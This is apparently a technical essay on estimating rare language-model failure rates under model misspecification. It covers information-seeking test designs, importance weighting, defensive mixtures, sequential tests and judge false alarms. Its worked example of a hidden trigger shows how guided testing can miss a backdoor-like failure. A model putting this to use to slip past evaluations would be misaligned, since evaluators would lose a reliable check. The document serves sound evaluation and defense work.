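A design that seeks information depends on its assumed statistical model even more than an extrapolation does. As Huan and colleagues explain, the tester has to use the model to predict the possible results of each candidate test and how they would improve the estimate. The tester then uses the same model to interpret the actual results. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes how failures arise, the design can choose prompts that would be informative only if the model were true. The chosen tests can also be so unlike real traffic that the fitted model is wrong about most of it. Finally, the posterior can narrow around a wrong value, so that more tests make the tester more confident in the error.

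### A hidden trigger

Suppose a classifier scores every prompt for risk, and one prompt in 10,000 scores high. The tester assumes that high-risk prompts fail with an unknown probability θ and that ordinary prompts fail a trillion times less often. If θ is 1%, high-risk prompts contribute one in a million to the failure rate p, and ordinary prompts contribute almost nothing. Neyman allocation based on these rates puts 9,900 of 10,000 tests on high-risk prompts and 100 on ordinary ones.

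Suppose θ really is 1%, but one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that the risk score doesn't detect, and the language model fails on such prompts half the time. The trigger adds five failures per million prompts, so the true rate is six per million.

| | Guided design | Plain random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on ordinary prompts | 100 | about 9,999 |
| Chance of drawing a trigger prompt | 0.1% | 9.5% |
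| Chance of seeing the trigger cause a failure | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Usual number of failures | about 99 | 0 |
| Usual conclusion about p | 1 in a million, give or take 10% | at most 300 in a million |

Plain random testing gives a correct upper limit, though it is 50 times the true rate. The guided design gives a precise estimate that is only one-sixth of the true rate. Without the assumed model, the guided results would support a much weaker claim, because 100 ordinary tests with no failures only put an upper limit of about 3% on the ordinary failure rate.

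All three harms appear here. Under the assumed model, an ordinary test result has an entropy of about 5 × 10^−13 bits, so the test seems worthless, but the true entropy is about 200 million times larger.

The unrepresentative tests also bias the fit, no matter how many the tester runs. With unlimited random tests, the value of θ that makes the results most probable is 5.7%. The fitted model then wrongly attributes the trigger's failures to high-risk prompts, but its estimate of p is 5.7 in a million, which is nearly right. With unlimited tests in the guided proportions, this value of θ is 1% and the estimate of p stays at one in a million.

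More tests also shrink the error bar around the wrong value. The true rate is about 50 standard errors above the estimate after 10,000 guided tests, and nearly 160 after 100,000.

Even a failure caused by the trigger would barely change the model-based estimate. Bayes' rule compares only different values of θ within the model, so a 100th failure raises the estimate by about 1%, even though the model's probability of any failure among the 100 ordinary tests was about one in a trillion. A tester who compared the results with that probability would reject the model at once, but only about one guided campaign in 2,000 would include such a failure.

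### Active learning bias in experiments

Statisticians call the second harm active learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using simulated data from a quadratic curve. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and chose each of 100 measurements either at random or for its EIG. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments and scored each fitted curve on how well it predicted new observations from the whole range.

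When the experimenter fitted a quadratic or a cubic, choosing measurements by EIG reduced the prediction error faster than choosing them at random, and both methods approached the same final error. When the experimenter fitted a straight line, choosing by EIG ended with a larger error than choosing at random. The bias also grew with misspecification, which the researchers measured as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to that of the best-fitting model.

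They had expected a worse model to increase the error by leading to worse measurements. But in this type of regression, the EIG design depends only on the assumed curve, the noise level and the prior, not on the results, so it placed measurements at the same points however far the truth departed from the assumed curve. The extra error came from fitting a worse model to the same unrepresentative data.

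The pattern also appeared in a simulation of people accepting or rejecting gambles. The experimenter assumed expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and chose questions from a set of 200 gambles. Choosing by EIG was faster and did no harm when the simulated people followed that theory. But when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, it led to systematically worse predictions than choosing questions at random.

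In the regression experiments, the bias disappeared when the experimenter assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100. Almost all of the improvement remained when the researchers kept the original measurement points and changed only the noise level used in fitting. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, which divides each squared error by the assumed noise variance, so a standard deviation ten times larger makes the scaled error of the same wrong line 100 times smaller.

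This remedy doesn't apply directly to failure rates. A pass-or-fail result has no separate noise level to raise, because its variance depends only on the probability of failure. The nearest equivalent is to assume a minimum failure probability for every prompt, which broadens the model.

Active learning bias does not arise when the model is correct or more flexible than necessary. Without the trigger, the guided design in the example would estimate p to within about 10% using far fewer tests than plain random testing. The bias also doesn't affect a reweighted estimate such as importance sampling's, though in the example that estimate would still be about one in a million in nearly every campaign.

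### Errors that add up or cancel

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide a fitted model's prediction error into three parts. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation that the assumed model allows, and f̂ the function fitted to the chosen tests. Averaging over the inputs in use,

E[(f̂ − f\*)²] = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

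The three terms measure misspecification, estimation error and the interaction between them. The interaction is positive when the fitted function misses the best approximation in the same direction as the best approximation misses the truth. The errors then amplify each other, whereas errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

In the trigger example, θ = 1% gives the lowest squared error against f\*, the true failure probability of each prompt. This holds whichever prompts the tester chooses, because no plausible θ makes the assumed model predict failures on ordinary prompts. (Maximum likelihood gave 5.7% for random tests because likelihood penalizes nearly impossible failures much more heavily.) Almost all the error then comes from misspecification, which no choice of tests can reduce. A method can therefore predict individual prompts almost perfectly and still miss most of the failure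 rate. Here the average squared error is only 2.5 in a million, but the estimate of p is too low by a factor of six.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. One term of this limit is the square of the worst misfit times the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. In the example, the worst misfit is 0.5 and the largest ratio is 100, for ordinary prompts, so the term equals 25. The squared error of a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit offers no guarantee here.

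This analysis leads to two new rules for choosing tests. The first, R-I, multiplies EIG by a factor that rewards tests for making the whole set of tests resemble the inputs in use. The second, R-IDeA, adds a factor meant to favor tests that make the errors cancel. Since the true function is unknown, R-IDeA trains a second predictor to fit the results so far but make different predictions from the main one, then favors inputs where the two differ.

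The researchers compared these rules with random selection and ordinary EIG in three simulated problems: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating sources of sound, and choosing when to take blood samples in a drug study. R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three when the assumed model was wrong. In the sound and drug problems, its tests were the least representative of the inputs in use, so representativeness cannot explain its advantage there.

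In the trigger example, a rule that rewards representative tests would move many of them to ordinary prompts. Its chance of drawing a trigger prompt would be at most 9.5%, the same as plain random testing. The second predictor in R-IDeA could differ from the first on ordinary prompts in general, but it could not identify which of them contain the trigger.

### Broader models and tests for discrepancy

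The most direct fix is to assume a more flexible model. Sloman and colleagues suggest models such as Gaussian processes, along with some exploratory tests that maximizing EIG would not select. A Gaussian process based on the risk score could not separate trigger prompts from other ordinary prompts with the same score, but it could represent a higher average failure rate among ordinary prompts.

The tester could also add the ordinary failure rate to the model as a separate unknown. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of that rate after 100 ordinary tests with no failures is about 1%, far larger than the contribution from high-risk prompts. A design chosen to estimate p would then use nearly all its tests on ordinary prompts. This avoids the false precision but loses most of the guided design's saving.

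*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes two criteria that compare the assumed model with a possible true one. Expected generalized information gain measures how much closer an experiment would move the experimenter's beliefs to those that the true model supports. It would be negative for the guided design, whose final posterior gives the true rate of six in a million less probability than almost any reasonable prior would. Expected discriminatory information measures how well an experiment could reveal that the assumed model is wrong. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true model's predicted distribution of results to the assumed model's.

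In one example, an experimenter believes that a weight on a spring is alone, but it is really attached to a second weight. Measuring only velocity gave the most information about the assumed system, but measuring a mixture of position and velocity was better at exposing the second weight. In a simplified model of an F-16 fighter aircraft, giving up a little ordinary expected information gain (EIG) made the results considerably less sensitive to errors in the assumed dynamics.

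If the tester specifies a model with the trigger as the alternative, the discriminatory criterion correctly assigns all 10,000 tests to ordinary prompts. Both models predict the same results on high-risk prompts, so only ordinary tests can distinguish them, and each provides about 0.0001 nats. Even with this allocation, the chance of seeing the trigger cause a failure would be only about 5%. Raising it to 95% would take about 600,000 ordinary tests.

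Both criteria need an alternative model to compare with. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible alternatives or measuring how sensitive the results are to small changes in the assumed model. A tester who hasn't thought of hidden triggers would leave them out of the set, and small changes to θ wouldn't reveal them either.

### Trusting the results less

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the tester learns from data instead of adding alternative models. They replace Bayes' rule with

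posterior ∝ prior × e^(−ωℓ)

where ℓ is a loss that measures how badly a parameter setting fits the result, and ω controls how much the data count. Using the negative log-likelihood as the loss with ω = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The researchers also developed a matching version of EIG, so that the same loss guides both the choice of tests and the interpretation of their results.

The main approach used a loss that gives less weight to results far from what the model predicts. In the drug study, where each result had a 50% chance of being an outlier, it usually gave the best predictions. It did worse than standard Bayesian design when the assumed model was correct, because it learned more slowly. When the task was to locate two signal sources and the assumed noise distribution was only slightly wrong, standard Bayesian design still used the data effectively.

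The outlier-resistant loss requires derivatives with respect to the result, which a pass-or-fail outcome doesn't have. It would also be unsuitable for the trigger example because it discounts outliers. An outlier in a drug study may be a faulty measurement, but an unexpected failure on an ordinary prompt is the most important result the campaign could produce.

A simpler version keeps the ordinary likelihood and sets ω below 1. With ω = 0.2, the 99 failures count as about 20, so the relative standard error rises from 10% to about 22%, but the estimate stays close to one in a million. For the upper end of the 95% interval to come near the true rate of six in a million, ω would have to be about 0.01, which would count the 99 failures as roughly one. If the trigger were ten times as common, the true rate would still lie well outside that interval.

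### Preparing for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true distribution that makes the experiment least informative. If the opponent could choose any distribution, it would make the results independent of the parameters, and no design would be informative. The paper therefore limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one.

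The solution uses a number α between 0 and 1. The experimenter raises the likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule, which has the same effect as setting ω below 1. When α is close to 1, the value of a design is roughly

EIG − ((1 − α)/2) × Var

where Var is the variance of the information gain from one possible result to another. The experimenter has to choose α in advance, according to how much they trust the model.

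The researchers tested this approach on a linear regression with more extreme values than the experimenter expected, and on a comparison of two options whose success rates varied more than expected. Ordinary Bayesian intervals contained the true parameters much less often than they should have, and lowering α improved their coverage. In the two-option comparison, α = 0.115 cut the typical error by about a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. In the regression, lowering α cut the error by only about 4% at best, but choosing a good design had already cut it by more than half compared with random designs.

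This method protects how much the tester learns about the model's parameters, not the estimate of p. Raising the ordinary failure rate from its assumed value to its true value adds only about 0.0001 nats of divergence per ordinary test, so even a small limit on divergence could allow it. But the opponent chooses changes that make the tests less informative about θ, and the tester still estimates p at about one in a million. If the assumed model gives failures on ordinary prompts zero probability, the divergence is infinite, and no finite limit allows such failures.

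### Putting a price on an unknown failure mode

The hidden trigger can influence an information-seeking design only if the tester gives it some probability. Suppose the tester gives probability π to the existence of this particular trigger. An ordinary test then provides about

π × (5 × 10^−6) × ln(1/π)

nats about whether it exists. After n high-risk tests, another one provides about 1/(2n) nats about θ. The table shows how many high-risk tests a design would run before it switched to ordinary prompts, depending on whether it maximizes information about θ and the trigger or minimizes the expected variance of p.

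| Prior probability of the trigger | Information about θ and the trigger | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 million | 8,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 million | 89,000 |
| 0 | Never switches | Never switches |

(Neyman allocation reserved 100 ordinary tests in the example because it estimates each group separately. A Bayesian design that links both groups through θ has no such need.)

With a 1% prior probability, a design that targets the variance of p would use about 1,100 of 10,000 tests on ordinary prompts. Even if the trigger exists, those tests would have only about a 0.5% chance of showing it cause a failure. The maximin criterion makes these tests less attractive because their information would come almost entirely from rare, surprising failures. At this prior, the share of an ordinary test's value removed by the criterion's variance penalty is about 2.3 times the share removed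 from a late high-risk test's value.

The last row of the table applies to all of these repairs. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the test results. Lowering ω or α makes the tester less confident about the possibilities already in the model but does not add new ones. The discrepancy criteria can include the trigger only after someone has described it. A reserve of random tests can find the trigger without that description, but it must be large enough to have a reasonable chance of doing so.

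### When no failure has been seen

When testing finds no failures, the prior has great influence even if the model is broad enough to include the truth. Suppose a million independent random tests all pass, and the developer wants to know the chance that the next billion uses will also have no failures.

| Prior belief about the failure rate | Chance of no failures in the next billion uses |
|---|---|
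| Uniform | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 3.2% |
| 10% chance that failure is impossible, otherwise uniform | 99.999% |
| 10% chance that failure is impossible, otherwise the worst case | 10% |

The third prior gives such a confident answer because a uniform prior assigns very little probability to very low but nonzero rates. After a million passes, the only plausible explanation left seems to be that the behavior never happens. The fourth prior puts the other 90% on a rate of around one in 100 million. A system with that rate would almost certainly pass a million tests and then fail about ten times in a billion uses, so the developer learns almost nothing about the question from the tests.

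The last row is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. The method then finds which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable answer.

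They applied it to the claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 uses correctly. With a uniform prior, the claim requires 4,602 tests without a failure. They then kept the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000), but placed the probability within each range where it was least favorable to the claim. The requirement rose to 46,861 tests. Moving the upper boundary to one in 50,000 changed the requirement to 39,294 tests, and moving it to one in 100,000 changed it to 40,440.

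In the first of these cases, the worst prior puts almost all its probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. Software with that failure rate has only about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of passing 46,861 tests. But the uniform prior gave the two lower ranges a total probability of one in 10,000, so even after the software passes every test, the higher rate is still the most likely explanation.

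Salako and Muhammad emphasize that no prior is conservative for every question, because the worst prior depends on the claim, the results and the assessor's stated beliefs. The method can also give a useless answer if those beliefs are too vague. For example, if the assessor has specified only two ranges and testing has found a failure, the worst-case chance of future success is zero, no matter how many tests passed.

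The same reasoning shows how doubt changes the estimate in the trigger example. Suppose the tester is 99% sure that ordinary prompts never fail, but has no idea what their failure rate would be otherwise. After 100 ordinary tests with no failures, the worst-case expected value of p is about 38 in a million, compared with the guided design's estimate of one in a million. After 10,000 ordinary tests with no failures, it falls to about 1.4 in a million, which is still below the true rate because the tester started with only a 1% probability that ordinary prompts could fail.

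These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor is unsure of this. They use a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely, and apply it to a nuclear safety system with a target failure rate of one in 10,000. With a 5% prior probability that successive results are positively correlated, worst-case confidence that the system meets the target rises at first as tests pass, but eventually falls toward zero.

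A simplified version shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system misses the target but the tests are all alike, so if one passes, they all do. Otherwise the tests are independent, and the failure rate has a Beta(1, 10,000) prior, with a mean of about one in 10,000. Confidence that the system meets the target is 60% before testing and rises to 82% after 20,000 passes, but it falls to 63% after 100,000 and 16% after a million. So many passes are unlikely with independent tests unless the failure rate is extremely low, but almost certain if the tests cannot reveal the failures.

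Salako and Zhao suggest that such a run of passes may occur because the tests are easier than real use or because the procedure that checks the results is missing failures. They found that doubts about negative correlation had no apparent effect on confidence. When the assessor ruled out positive correlation, confidence rose toward certainty as the passes accumulated.

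## Estimates and stopping rules that survive a wrong model

A tester can use the model to choose prompts but calculate the rate only from the observed failures and each prompt's known probability of selection. A wrong model then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a tester has a pool of a million logged prompts, and a surrogate model marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. The tester selects each suspicious prompt with probability 1/2 and each ordinary one with probability 1/1,000, which gives about 1,500 tests. Each failure on a suspicious prompt counts as two failing prompts, and each failure on an ordinary prompt counts as 1,000. Dividing the sum of these counts by a million gives the estimated failure rate for the pool.

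This is inverse-probability weighting, the equivalent of importance sampling for a finite pool. A failing prompt with selection probability π adds 1/π to the total when the tester selects it and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, whatever the surrogate predicted for it. The method requires every prompt to have a positive selection probability that the tester knows. Prompts that a red team picked by hand have no known selection probabilities, so no weighting can turn their results into a rate.

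The calculation is harder when each result influences the next choice. A prompt's overall chance of selection then depends on every course the campaign might have taken. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, avoid this problem by using only q_m, the probability of the m-th choice given everything observed before it. If the tester draws from a pool of N prompts without repeats and c_m is 1 for a failure, the m-th test gives the estimate

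a_m = c_m/(Nq_m) + (1/N) Σ c_t

where the sum runs over the earlier tests. The sum counts the failures already found, and the first term estimates the failures among the remaining prompts. Each a_m is unbiased, but their plain average gives early tests too much weight. The researchers therefore combine them into the levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, which multiplies the m-th of M results by

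v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

and averages the products. With 10,000 prompts and 100 tests, a first choice made with ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.11, and one made with a tenth of it gets 9.9. If the tester chooses uniformly or tests the whole pool, every weight is 1.

A rule that always takes the highest-scoring prompt gives all the others a selection probability of zero, so the weights can't fully remove the bias. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt uniformly at random with a small probability ε and following the rule otherwise.

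### How active testing has performed

Active testing applies these weights to the evaluation of a trained model. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used it on image classifiers, where the expensive step was having a person label each test image. With other neural networks as surrogates, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two image collections and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the same kind of selection clearly overestimated the error because it favored difficult images.

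They also found that mutual information, the usual expected-information-gain score for training a classifier, was a poor way to choose test images. It gives low scores to images whose labels are inherently unpredictable, but those images contribute to the error rate too. In another experiment, choosing images by the tested network's own uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, probably because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. Using a different type of model, a random forest, as the surrogate worked best.

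*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied LURE to text classification by Llama 2 models. They gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and never updated it. Across the settings they tried, the median reduction in error compared with uniform sampling was 32%, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. Because this surrogate was crude, they chose LURE over an alternative that averages the surrogate's predictions across the pool.

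The results were worse when models wrote out full answers. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of LURE on the same four benchmarks where their stratified method beat uniform sampling, and neither version beat it. The surrogate sometimes assigned a low selection probability to a question that was hard for the target model, and the resulting large weight dominated the estimate. The stratified method avoids this by giving every question in a group the same weight and limiting how much the weights differ between groups.

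### Right on average, low in almost every campaign

Suppose 50 suspicious prompts and 20 ordinary ones in the pool of a million would fail, so the true rate is 70 in a million. In 98% of campaigns, the tester selects none of the 20 failing ordinary prompts and reports about 50 in a million, with a standard error of about 7. In nearly all the others, the tester selects one and reports about 1,050 in a million. The estimates average 70 in a million across campaigns, but no single campaign is likely to report a figure near that.

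Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this kind of error can stay hidden. In their theorem, an input has a standard normal distribution and fails if it is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centered on γ, which covers the upper region well but almost never reaches the lower one. As γ grows, the estimator's true relative variance grows exponentially, but with any realistic number of samples, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone and the variance measured from the samples remains moderate.

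*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which inputs fail above 4 or below −4.04. The true rate is 5.8 in 100,000. With 1,000 samples from a proposal centered on 4, the tester would almost certainly report about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 46% too low, with a standard error of about 7% of the estimate. The estimator is unbiased only because about one sample in 2 × 10^15 would land in the lower region, with a weight of at least 31 billion.

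The proposal can also miss the larger region. If all inputs below −3 failed, rather than only those below −4.04, the same proposal would give an estimate about 44 times too low, and the measured error would still be about 7%.

Arief and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. An importance sampler that had found only one region gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. An importance sampler whose proposal could cover both regions was accurate.

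Their remedy is to estimate an upper bound on the rate. They assume that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every respect also fails. A passing test therefore proves that all milder inputs are safe, and they count every input not yet proved safe as a possible failure. In the two-dimensional problem, the resulting bounds always contained the true rate. Prompts have no natural order from mild to extreme, so the guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

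### When a missed region does little harm

Bai and colleagues argue that testers don't always need to cover every failure region. They study problems in which the failure rate falls exponentially as a threshold rises and one region is more likely than the rest. A proposal distribution aimed only at that region becomes accurate as failures get rarer, as long as the number of samples stays moderate. The estimate's variance may be enormous, but it comes from samples that the tester will almost certainly never draw.

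One experiment added random noise to an image of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network misread it. A week of computing revealed 100 failure regions, and there were probably more. Covering 41 regions instead of one made no noticeable difference to the estimates, which also agreed with plain random testing where that was feasible.

However, in a simulated random walk where two regions were equally likely, a proposal that covered only one gave an estimate of 0.94 in 10 million, with a 95% margin of error of 0.06. A proposal that covered both gave 1.9 in 10 million. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that taking more samples is not a practical fix for such errors and call for better ways to detect them.

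An estimate that is half the true rate may be good enough to tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-thousand danger. But the theorem applies when the tester has found the most likely failure region. A surrogate trained on a language model's known failures may instead lead the tester to the kind of failure that red teams happened to look for.

### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture limits the damage from a bad proposal by reserving some tests for random prompts. With probability ε, the tester draws a prompt from the original distribution D, and otherwise from the guided proposal H. The combined proposal is

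G(x) = εD(x) + (1 − ε)H(x)

Since G(x) is at least εD(x), the weight D(x)/G(x) can never exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10.

This cap also limits the variance. The average squared result is Σ D²q/G, which is at most p/ε, so the estimate is never less precise than plain random testing with a fraction ε of the tests. If H is a good proposal, adding the random tests multiplies the average squared result by at most 1/(1 − ε), an increase of at most about 11% when ε is 0.1. The table shows the tradeoff for 100,000 tests. The last column assumes that H never produces the hidden failure.

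| Random share ε | Largest weight | Most tests needed, relative to plain random testing | Largest increase in average squared result | Chance of seeing a hidden failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 times | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 times | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 times | 100% | 39% |

The mixture doesn't make a hidden region much easier to find. In the example with failures above 4 and below −4.04, 1,000 tests with ε = 0.1 include only about 100 random draws, which together have a 0.3% chance of reaching the lower region, so the tester would still usually report about half the true rate.

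A failure in the random share changes the estimate sharply. With 10,000 tests in the earlier hidden-trigger example, a 10% random share would raise the apparent relative error only from about 10% to 10.5%. The random tests would have a 0.5% chance of finding the trigger, but finding it once would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 1,000 in a million. The same failure barely changed the model-based estimate.

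When the proposal is an altered copy of the language model, the tester should choose between the copy and the original once per answer. If ε is 0.1, the weight of the whole answer is then at most 10, regardless of its length. If the tester instead mixed the two models' probabilities at every token, the cap would be 10 per token, or 10^200 for a 200-token answer.

### What diagnostics miss

Testers often check a weighted estimate by calculating its effective sample size:

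ESS = (Σw)²/Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. In Bai and colleagues' example, without a defensive mixture, about 500 of the 1,000 samples are failures. Their weights give an effective sample size of about 180, which seems adequate even though none of the failures are from the lower region.

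A second check is that the weights of all the samples, including passes, should average about 1. In this example, the average would typically be around 0.2, which correctly indicates that the samples cover little of the original distribution. But it would be the same if the lower region were perfectly safe. With a defensive mixture, the average would be close to 1, so the estimate would pass this check even though 99.7% of campaigns would still miss the lower region.

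Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that standard diagnostic checks can hide large errors in this way. Resampling the results has the same limitation. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error of a single campaign by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, which is useful for fairly common mistakes. For rare dangers, resampling cannot add a kind of failure that was missing from the campaign's results.

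### Stopping when the results look good

Selection weights correct for which tests the tester ran, but not for the decision to stop. Suppose the true failure rate p is one in a million, and the tester runs random tests until the first failure and reports 1/n, where n is the number of tests run. The average report is about p · ln(1/p), or 14 times the true rate, because early failures produce very high estimates. A tester who plans to stop at the K-th failure can correct this by reporting (K − 1)/(n − 1), which is unbiased. The relative error then depends almost entirely on K, but the tester can't know in advance how many tests it will take to reach K failures.

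Confidence limits also fail when a developer keeps checking them. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and the developer wants to show that it is lower. They recalculate the ordinary 95% upper limit after every test and stop once it falls below one in 10,000. Within 100,000 tests, they would wrongly declare success about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Without a cap on the number of tests, every campaign would eventually end in false success.

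### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets the tester check after every result. It compares two possible rates by tracking their likelihood ratio, the probability of the results at the higher rate divided by their probability at the lower rate. For example, a tester might compare rates of one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 and accept a 5% chance of error in each direction.

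1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 10, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate.
3. After each pass, multiply it by 0.9999/0.99999, which lowers it by about 0.009%.
4. Accept the higher rate if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Accept the lower rate if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, run another test.

With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19, low enough to accept the lower rate, after ln(19)/0.00009, or about 32,700, tests. Each failure adds about 25,600 tests to that number. Accepting the higher rate takes at least two failures, and two are enough if both occur within the first 18,400 tests.

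On average, the test takes about 42,000 results if the lower rate is true and 25,000 if the higher rate is true. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error limits needs about 63,000. Wald's boundaries are approximate, and here the actual chance of error is about 2% when the lower rate is true and slightly over 5% when the higher rate is true.

Accepting the lower rate doesn't establish that p is at most 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, 32,700 tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 9 in 100,000, just below the higher rate. If the true rate is between the two, such as 4 in 100,000, the procedure can easily accept either one. The calculation also holds only for plain random testing, because a guided proposal changes how often tests fail.

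### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

One way to construct the interval is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a candidate rate r at odds that would be fair if r were the true rate. The gambler bets according to a prior over possible rates. After n tests, the gambler's wealth is the probability of the results averaged over that prior, divided by their probability at rate r. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester therefore rejects every r against which the gambler has reached $20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

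The table compares the upper limits from this method with ordinary 95% limits, using a Beta(1, 1,000,000) prior with a mean of about one in a million. For simplicity, each interval uses only the gambler's current wealth.

| Random tests | Failures | Ordinary limit, per million | Limit valid at any stopping time, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 30 | 31 |
| 1 million | 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
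| 1 million | 1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The prior here affects the width of the intervals but not their 95% guarantee. If it is badly wrong, the gambler wins money more slowly and the intervals are wider. An ordinary Bayesian interval can lose its 95% coverage when the prior is wrong.

A similar method works for guided tests if the weights have a cap. Suppose the tester uses a defensive mixture with ε = 0.1 and draws prompts with replacement. Each weighted result Z lies between 0 and 10 and averages p, even if earlier results influenced the choice of proposal. After each test, the gambler can multiply their wealth by 1 + λ(r − Z), with λ at most 1/10. If the true rate is r, these bets are fair, and the gambler gains whenever a test passes.

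After n tests with no failures, the gambler's wealth is at most (1 + r/10)^n, which reaches $20 when r is about 30/n. A million guided tests without a failure therefore support an upper limit of 30 in a million, compared with 3 in a million for plain random testing of a fixed size. The random tenth of the tests would support the same limit of 30 alone, because the other tests might all have missed the region where the model fails.

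## Errors in the judge and in the prompt distribution

Selection weights and confidence sequences protect an estimate against a wrong model of where failures lie, but not against a judge's mistakes or test prompts that differ from the ones users send. Either problem can add more error than a better design removes.

### A good judge and a rare failure

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. A million random tests would give roughly these results:

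| | Failures | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 9 | 1,000 |
| Judge passes | 1 | 998,990 |

The judge is right 99.9% of the time, but the apparent failure rate is about one in 1,000, which is 101 times the true rate. Only one flag in 112 is a real failure. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. They point out that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed violations do.

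Choosing prompts more cleverly doesn't remove this bias, because reweighting recovers the rate at which the judge would flag ordinary traffic, which includes false alarms. In the earlier example with everyday, sensitive and flagged requests, Neyman allocation cut the relative error from 31% to 4.9%. With this judge, estimates from both designs would average nearly 11 times the true rate.

The better design makes the false alarms easier to remove. The judge would flag about 670 of the design's 100,000 tests, and 85% of those would be real failures. A person could review them all in a few days. A surrogate model trained on unreviewed flags from random tests would mostly learn which harmless outputs the judge flags by mistake.

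### Correcting the apparent rate

Let a be the share of outputs that the judge flags, s its recall (the share of failures it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs it flags). Then a = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It gives the right answer if the tester knows a, s and f exactly. But in the example, a is 0.001009 and f is 0.001, so the estimate depends on the tiny difference between them. If the tester's figure for f is 1% too low, the estimate is 2.1 in 100,000. If it is 1% too high, the estimate is negative.

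*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this limit with a much more common event. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers were similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the apparent rate fell below 3.2%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

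[a(1 − a)/n + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀]/(s − f)²

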